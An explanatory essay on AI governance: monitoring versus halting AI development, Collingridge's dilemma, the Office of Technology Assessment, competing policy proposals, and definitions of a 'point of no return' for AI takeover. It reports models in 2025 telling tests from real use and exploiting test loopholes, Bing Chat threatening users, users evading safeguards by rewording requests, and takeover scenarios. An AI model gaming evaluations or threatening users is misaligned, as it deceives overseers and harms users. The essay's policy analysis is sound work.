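# Monitoring AI Without Halting It, and the Idea of a Point of No Return

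## What does it mean to monitor a technology instead of stopping it?

Monitoring a technology means continually collecting and analysing information about what it can do, who uses it, how fast it is changing and what harm it causes. Medicines regulators do this when they gather reports of side effects from drugs already on sale. Monitoring alone does not limit a technology's development. In AI governance, the word also refers to the policy position that governments should follow AI closely, let development continue, and step in when the evidence justifies it. People who hold this position rely on seeing danger before a "point of no return", after which nobody can do much to prevent it.

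The problem of when to act on a technology whose effects nobody yet knows is older than AI. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote the best-known statement of it in 1980, after the United States Congress had set up an office to deal with it.

### Four things a government can do

A government can leave a new technology alone, relying on general law and gathering no special information. It can monitor the technology. It can restrict it while development goes on, by limiting who may use it or requiring tests before sale. Or it can halt a line of development, for a time or for good.

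Recent American policy on AI offers examples of most of these. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration wanted a single national framework in their place, so this was only partly a case of leaving AI alone. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) shows the same administration intervening much more by that month. Trump introduced a form of monitoring by asking the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to submit them voluntarily for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The administration also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners,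 and it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, a rival developer, to withdraw two models from the public. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. The controls on Anthropic were a severe restriction rather than a halt, because they cut off access to finished models but didn't stop the company from developing new ones.

A government that restricts or halts a technology still has to monitor it. Under a restriction, it has to check that developers comply and that the limits still match the danger. Under a halt, it has to look for secret work and find out when it can safely lift the halt. The debate over whether to monitor a technology or halt it is therefore about what developers may do while the evidence is still coming in.

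### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge began *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid them. His dilemma is that the two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, people can change a technology easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

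In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but the car is hard to change. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many others.

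One can respond to the dilemma by trying to predict better or by trying to keep the technology easy to control for longer. Collingridge thought that most people had tried prediction and that it could not work. Standard decision theory deals with choice under risk, where the chooser can list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and pick the option with the best expected result. He argued that people make choices about a young technology under ignorance, because they cannot list all the possible outcomes.

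Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. By this he meant that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does only small damage, which they can soon undo at little expense. This depends partly on watching for errors and partly on how people build the technology. An energy system of many small units leaves a government more room to change course than one of a few huge plants, though it gives up some economies of scale. Collingridge found the same troublesome features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle: years between decision and operation, very large units, heavy capital costs, and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

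Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often reduce Collingridge's remedy to monitoring and a continual search for error. His list also included keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. Monitoring AI gains nothing if errors can no longer be corrected by the time they are reported, so an advocate of monitoring who appeals to Collingridge has to show that errors will remain practical to correct as well as that they will be found.

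He also saw several ways monitoring can go wrong. Competition between firms or states leads people to seriously consider fewer options and to criticise the favoured one less. Forecasts can bring about what they predict. Planners who expect demand for electricity to grow build more power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to confirm the forecast. A field may also rely too heavily on one authority. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading expert on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

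Croy doubts that the remedy can work without prediction, because easy correction costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor it. Knowing that errors will occur doesn't justify spending heavily to catch them either, since they might be rare or trivial. Collingridge's answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. That seems right, since one can tell that a small plant is easier to close than a large one without forecasting why anyone would want to close it. But it doesn't establish what the flexibility is worth, and on that question Croy's argument is stronger. He would drop the assumption that people are either ignorant or too late. An electric car in 1990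 was also a new technology, yet its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Most technologies fall between these extremes, and for these he advises developers to keep at least some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

For monitoring, the upshot is that it needs some prediction, if only enough to know what to measure.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

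Eight years before Collingridge's book, Congress created an institution to give it early knowledge of what technologies would do. Members wanted it because many proposals for new technology came from the executive branch, whose experts then testified for them, and Congress had few experts of its own to question those witnesses. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

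*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Office was to trace cause and effect where it could, compare alternative technologies and programmes, and identify missing data. Its governing board consisted of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and a non-voting director. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and federal agencies had to hand over information on request. However, the Office could not run laboratories or test facilities, and it had no authority to restrict any technology. Its role was to monitor, and Congress decided how to act on its findings. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary on the new law in *Resources*, pointed out that assessment could be used to speed up technologies as well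 as slow them down, since markets may neglect some desirable ones.

The Act relies on foresight more than Collingridge would have, but its duty to identify alternatives is close to his advice to keep options open.

Over two decades the Office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Their subjects included acid rain, genetic testing, electronic surveillance and nuclear waste. The Office's yearly budget grew from $2 million to a peak of $21.3 million. Its reports laid out options without recommending any, because its founders wanted it to inform Congress and leave the decisions to lawmakers.

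In 1993 the Office published a study of weapons of mass destruction, which estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released over Washington in the right weather, could kill up to three million people. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, in *The New Republic*, reports that lawmakers cited the study at a hearing in November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed people in several states. By then the Office had been closed for six years. The episode is good evidence that careful early analysis stays useful, but weaker evidence that it works as an early warning, because lawmakers were using the study after the attacks had happened.

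Friends and critics of the Office alike probably complained most often that it was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Other critics said that the Office duplicated the work of existing agencies. Some also accused it of bias, most sharply over its study of President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called that study "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a former congressman, later defended it, arguing that the Office's staff could see that the system would not work as claimed, and said so. Whoever was right, the dispute shows how a monitor can lose political support over a finding that damages a major programme.

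In 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers on a promise of smaller government, Congress withdrew the Office's funding. It never repealed the Act, so the Office still exists in law, without staff or money. Congress later turned to its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In the autumn of 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed reviving the old office under a new name. According to *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, in MeriTalk, the office would scan for emerging trends and have to answer lawmakers' requests for technical help within 14 days. The deadline is plainly meant to address the old complaint about speed. The bill specified no funding, according to FedScoop's report, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

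### How a frontier model is made

Monitoring AI mainly means monitoring a small number of very large models and the work that goes into them. A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It has billions of weights or more. They start out more or less random, so at first the model produces gibberish.

During training, the developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the actual text, and shift each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or solutions to programming problems that a computer can check automatically. Training and running a model both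 take computing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

A frontier training run is very expensive and requires the kind of specialised infrastructure that worried Collingridge, but the finished weights are a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. While the developer holds the only copy, it can retrain or withdraw the model, so a mistake may be easy to correct by Collingridge's standards. That is no longer true once others have copies.

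Developers train a model rather than programming its abilities line by line, and they discover much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. So the ignorance that Collingridge described at the start of a technology's life recurs, to some degree, with every new model.

### When AI does the research

AI systems are starting to do the research that produces these models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out some or all of this process. A researcher may ask a model for hypotheses and do everything else herself, or a company may set teams of AI systems to work on the whole process.

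If such automation went far enough, it could lead to recursive self-improvement. AI systems would find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which would then find further improvements, with people doing little or none of the work. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there was compute to run them.

Such a loop won't necessarily speed up forever, or at all. Progress accelerates if each generation of systems gains more research ability than the next improvement demands, and slows if good ideas become harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them. Experiments also use compute, which better software cannot create, and organisations take time to fit new tools into their work. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that evidence for the more dramatic scenarios was limited, but that at least some speed-up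 was plausible.

Even a moderate speed-up in AI research would worsen Collingridge's dilemma. Institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and they may not speed up along with the research. If they don't, the period in which people know the technology's effects and can still easily change course will get shorter.

Automation also changes how much an observer can see. AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than that of human researchers. But they may produce more code and experiments than people have time to review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

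## Why track AI rather than stop it, and who disagrees?

If AI speeds up its own research, people will have less time when they both understand the technology and can still steer it. One response is to restrict AI now, before that time runs out. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock instead want governments to spend heavily on preparation and, for now, restrict very little. They make this case in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

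### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock argue from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will cause, or how society should best handle them.
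3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term but start building the ability to regulate well now, in case it becomes clear that they must.

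Winter and Bullock leave others to defend the first assumption. The second is their reason for not restricting AI yet, and the fourth is their reason for not simply waiting. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help guard model weights against theft and hire many more experts. The strategy is "radical" in how much money it would require. They think a measure is worth funding even if it has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

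Winter and Bullock are relaxed about money because they expect the cost to fall on taxpayers rather than on innovation. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government dropped after Trump took office. By their estimate, about five companies would each have had to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. When the department consulted on the rule, none of the AI companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. This is good evidence that reporting would burden companies little, but weaker evidence about outside audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are more of a burden.

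They also argue against the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might endanger the public until its backers prove it safe. They say no revolutionary technology could pass that test, and that it doesn't account for the harm regulation can do. They object less to the European Union's milder version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating.

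A harder argument for them to answer is that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that research would continue in authoritarian states, so restricting it in democracies might not make extinction less likely, and that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They see no scientific way to weigh these possibilities against each other, so they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

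The rule of thumb is the weakest step in the essay. The historical record would look good whether or not a technology could wipe out humanity, because nobody would have survived to record one that did. Winter and Bullock also concede in a note that the benefits have sometimes depended on government intervention, as when the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-destroying chemicals.

Winter and Bullock have better evidence against regulating by prediction. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would not have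 covered the kind of system it was meant to regulate. Winter and Bullock chose these cases to support their argument, but the cases fit well with Collingridge's doubts about prediction.

The argument also needs a premise that Winter and Bullock don't list, which is that the need for regulation will become clear early enough to act on. They want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that they should, and warn that a government that starts preparing only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to act in proportion. But a government that prepared years earlier can also miss that chance if the danger becomes unmistakable only at the last moment. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day stop being sufficient, and that restrictions could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but they offer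 no test for recognising when that point has been reached.

They also do not recommend wider emergency powers. They grant that the classic disaster scenarios call for fast action by the executive, but they worry that officials could abuse such powers. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which, as they see it, officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its stance in a contract negotiation. The worry is reasonable, but without wider powers their well-prepared government would know much more than today's and be able to act only a little faster.

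### Permissionless innovation and "normal technology"

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants governments to do less. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which nobody needs approval to try something new. As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view. They think overregulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if nuclear plants had been affordable. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. Winter and Bullock infer that people who want no new rules for AI tacitly assume it won't become that powerful. Thierer could answer that governments can write new laws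 if it does, but this conflicts with the fourth assumption, that governments need years to prepare.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor openly make the sceptical assumption that AI will spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people remaining in control of it. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, as by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

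Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They liken it to an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Barring intervention, the asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because observing the world more closely today would probably not settle whether war will happen.

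If they are right, that is a good reason to keep watching. But the astronomers could measure the asteroid from a safe distance without bringing it any closer. With AI, some of the most useful evidence about a more capable system appears only after somebody has built one, so collecting the evidence may carry part of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can settle the question by estimating the probability of disaster and comparing costs with benefits. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the exact rules of the game. Nobody has a comparable record or set of rules for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. They would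 fund research into how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and require reports of failures. Above all, they would invest in resilience, a society's ability to keep working after a shock.

Kapoor and Narayanan return to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify keeping some products off the market. Their main example is computer security. When malicious programs began spreading across the early internet, defenders did not restrict access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, improved operating systems and issued fixes faster. Automated tools for finding flaws have long outperformed unaided experts, and attackers could freely use them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this took time and that for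 a while teenagers could bring down major websites. A society can survive damage of that kind and learn from it, so the example has less bearing on a disaster that leaves no chance to recover.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for them. They also call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers resilience as a substitute for restriction, because a government that fails to build resilience will have neither.

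Open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, pose a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour encouraging them, because competition and wide access help defenders. But they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments should therefore be ready to change course, though nobody can recall published weights, so a change would affect only later models.

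Winter and Bullock take transformative AI seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt most of the scenarios that worry people about it. Yet both pairs want transparency, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Since they agree on these measures despite disagreeing so much about the future, the case for the measures probably doesn't depend on either forecast being right.

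### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report is an assessment of the science by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it recommends no particular policies.

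This is close to Collingridge's dilemma about technologies becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues also worry about the same happening to bad rules.

Their account of why the evidence is slow suggests that waiting may not always improve it. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. During 2025, models also more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. If that trend continues, a government that waits a few years for better evidence could end up with worse evidence.

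The strength of the evidence also varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For dangers that might come with future abilities, researchers still rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Anyone who demands proof of actual harm before acting will therefore neglect these dangers, however serious they may be.

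Some developers have found a middle course between acting early and waiting. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could neither prove nor rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. This eased the dilemma because the safeguards were fairly cheap and the companies could change them later. But users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

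### How much evidence should a government need?

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in an online article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly said when he vetoed SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

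Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect these statements and reply to them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard can be self-defeating because regulation is often what produces the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI system for searching the web, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no law required one. As a result, outside researchers missed what they might have learned from the episode.

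They add that past experience is a poor guide to unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had helped engineers discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a sufficient one. It can't be a reason to postpone requiring developers to register large models or report incidents, because those requirements would supply the missing evidence. A company wrongly covered by such a rule would do some unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments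 could adopt on these grounds.

The best argument in the dispute answers Casado directly. If nobody understands the marginal risk, the government has a reason to make companies disclose what they know. Some people fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers. That is a little too hopeful, since an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this danger more seriously and look to elected politicians to supervise the agency.

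Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 article of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had business ties that it did not list. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

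Their comparison with the tobacco industry is also looser than they suggest. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". By then the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry's allies were disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence for the most extreme AI risks does not yet exist. The ozone layer, which they also mention, is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it.

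The two sides have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and treats disagreement among experts as a reason to speed that work up. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that policymakers could help scientists form a consensus, though it would be difficult. Both sides therefore want governments to seek evidence actively. Casper and colleagues leave open the harder question of how much evidence should justify a real restriction.

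### The case for halting

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The pause was meant to give developers and outside experts time to agree on safety rules, but the laboratories carried on training.

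The institute organised a second appeal in October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The 2023 letter had instead proposed a pause with a minimum length.

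Those conditions could be very hard to meet. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risk, because the rival camps start from different worldviews and evidence probably won't reconcile them. If so, a ban that waits for consensus might never end. Its supporters could reply that people who want to build something so dangerous should be able to convince other scientists first.

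The fullest argument for a halt comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes to "close the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which includes systems that excel at one task and general systems that answer questions without acting on their own.

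Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already provide such guarantees in other safety-critical fields. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can switch a system off, but such proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties.

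His central argument is that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, only later, but if it rushes, it could lose everything. He admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases, but he thinks researchers with good tools could get most of what people want from AI anyway.

When Winter and Bullock attack strict precaution, they have in mind a ban on AI research or a licence for every new system. Aguirre would leave most of AI alone, so this criticism does not really apply to the proposal. Their other argument does apply, which is that if powerful AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, waiting is dangerous too, and some of the people who would have benefited will die first. Aguirre's asymmetry may still hold, since a delayed cure is a smaller loss than extinction. But how much delay it justifies depends on how likely each disaster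 is, and the two sides have no agreed figures for that.

His proposed halt would also require a lot of monitoring. Somebody would have to judge when a tool was becoming autonomous, general and capable enough to fall under the ban, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute that judgement.

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock told supporters of a halt that an international treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that they should back preparation in the meantime. That is sensible advice as long as preparation doesn't become a substitute for action. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that vague calls for more research can become tokenism.

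### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection to halting AI is that competitors would continue. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the nuclear powers were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at great expense, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to replace. They see no equivalent for AI, because the basic techniques are well known and they think rivals, especially states, can match the most capable models within months.

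Aguirre replies that an AGI race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". If nobody can control such a system, winning the race is worth nothing. The argument about rivals therefore depends partly on whether AGI can be controlled. But even if Aguirre is right, a country that stops alone remains exposed to whatever the others build, so his reply supports a halt agreed among the leading countries better than a halt by one country.

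An agreed halt would need enforcement, and the two sides disagree about how practical that would be. Aguirre wants a major programme to build security mechanisms into AI chips so that governments can control the computing power behind the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the cost of training keeps falling, which makes watching data centres less and less practical. Both could be right at different times. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few years later somebody may be able to build an equally capable system with far fewer. Controls on chips would then delay a dangerous system without preventing it, and their value would depend on what people did with the delay.

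The objection is also a problem for those who would rather monitor. Suppose a government waits, collects excellent information and finds that its companies are about to build something catastrophic. Its rivals may be just as close. If competition makes a halt useless now, it could still do so then. Winter and Bullock answer that countries that share information today will find it easier to cooperate later. They can point to the British and American testing institutes, which already evaluate models together. But Britain and America are allies, and the objection is mainly about countries that aren't.

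### Is regulation hard to undo?

The remaining reason to hold back is that rules outlast the conditions they were written for. Winter and Bullock call regulation "sticky" because once a government commits to an approach, changing it is difficult and expensive. If they are right, a mistaken restriction could do damage for decades, so waiting for better information looks wiser.

The American record on AI is more mixed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after he took office, which also ended the proposed reporting rule. In June 2026 his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them within the month. Kapoor and Narayanan give an earlier example of restrictions that didn't last. The government once limited exports of encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions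 eventually reversed the policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Statutes are harder to change. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a poor law may stay in force for years because Congress doesn't get round to changing it. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update many details, but its core definitions are fixed in the law. The claim that regulation is sticky therefore holds much better for legislation than for executive action. This is a reason to leave details to agencies and to write rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, both of which Winter and Bullock recommend.

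Laws that forbid regulation are also hard to reverse. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed it because, once it passed, Congress would probably not have reversed it or replaced the state laws. Monitoring is easy to end. Congress ended the work of the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding. A government that chooses to watch now and act later has to keep funding the monitoring through changes of party and years when nothing alarming happens.

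## What exactly is a point of no return?

A government that plans to monitor AI now and act later needs to know when it would be too late to act. Writers on AI risk disagree about how to define that point, and some doubt that it is a single moment.

### Too late before anything happens

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". People planning a career in AI safety often ask how long they have until AI systems hold political control of the world, and he advised them to think about this earlier date instead. Someone who spends six years on a degree in order to help has wasted the effort if they finish after the point of no return, even if AI systems need another decade to gain control.

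Kokotajlo described three ways this could happen. In one, a laboratory has built an AGI that outperforms people, and keeps it confined because nobody knows how to align it with its makers' intentions. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned system could oppose the ones they release. Kokotajlo thinks it is too late to prevent an AI takeover at that stage, even if the conquest itself takes years.

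Another scenario involves only weak and specialised systems. They spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe. They also earn so much money that attempts to slow them down fail because of political opposition. The people who worried about AI wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

In the last scenario, AI isn't good at much except persuasion. Powerful factions have used it to make politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

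A government that tracked only the abilities of the most advanced models might see the confined AGI coming, provided the laboratory shared its test results. It could easily miss the persuasion scenario, which involves no generally powerful model. That scenario is also the hardest to put a date on, because propaganda and tribal politics are much older than AI and Kokotajlo doesn't say how bad they would have to get to reach the point of no return.

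### A falling ball and a net

The main objection came from a reader's comment on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The reader complained that Kokotajlo wrote as if the point of no return were a fact about the world, when it depends on what somebody can do about the danger.

The reader's example was a falling ball. Suppose somebody drops a 1 kg ball from a height of one kilometre, and somebody else wants to catch it in a net. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second, so its momentum (mass times speed) increases by 9.8 kg·m/s every second. If the net can hold up to 49 kg·m/s, the last chance to catch the ball comes after 49 ÷ 9.8 = 5 seconds. A net twice as strong can still catch it after 10 seconds. With either net, an uncaught ball lands after about 14.3 seconds.

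The point of no return at five seconds comes from comparing the ball with the net. Nothing happens to the ball itself at that moment, so studying a film of the fall frame by frame would reveal no sign of it. As the reader said, it would be strange to look up the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Without slowing AI down, a government can postpone its own point of no return by improving its ability to act, and this is more or less what Winter and Bullock want governments to do. But the point can also move closer. If an agency loses half its inspectors, it may have less time, even though no AI model has changed. So a government that relies on monitoring has to track its own abilities as well as those of AI.

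Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of the criticism. He pointed out that in his post he had defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people whose influence could shrink drastically. He had, but he didn't specify what the group could do, and in the ball example the point of no return depends on the strength of the net.

### Influence that drains away

The same reader's deeper objection was that influence over something as complicated as the future of AI probably declines continuously, so there may be no single event at which it all went wrong. On this view, a pessimist should think that most of the influence is already gone. Some was lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on AI alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo's post does mention that the loss might be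 gradual and might have begun years ago, but the reader thought he had treated this as an afterthought.

Kokotajlo replied that his definition rules out a point of no return in the past. He measures the loss against the influence a group has now, so the point comes when the group has lost most of that influence. For somebody in 2010, it might have been the founding of OpenAI five years later, while for somebody today it is still in the future.

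That works for a person choosing a career, who can't use influence she has already lost, but it works badly for a government that has to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose a government would have a 20 per cent chance of preventing some disaster if it acted today, that this chance halves every five years, and that "dried up" means nine-tenths of it has gone. Losing nine-tenths takes about 3.3 halvings, so the point of no return is 16.6 years away. Five years later the chance has fallen to 10 per cent, but if officials measure from there, the point of no return is again 16.6 years away. They could keep remeasuring indefinitely and never reach it. To avoid this, the government has to fix the limit in advance, for instance by deciding today that a chance below 2 per cent counts as too late. That limit also arrives after 16.6 years, but it doesn't move when officials measure again.

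One can also give up the idea of a single date. *Timelines to what*, an essay on Substack, recommends thinking of the important decisions about AI as having "a distribution, not a deadline". Its author reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a conversation, put roughly 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in the four years from 2029, 20 per cent in the next four years, and 40 per cent after 2036. The author understands Greenblatt's views on AI progress to imply about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the importance would still lie ahead at the end of 2032, nearly two years after the date that many people treat as the deadline.

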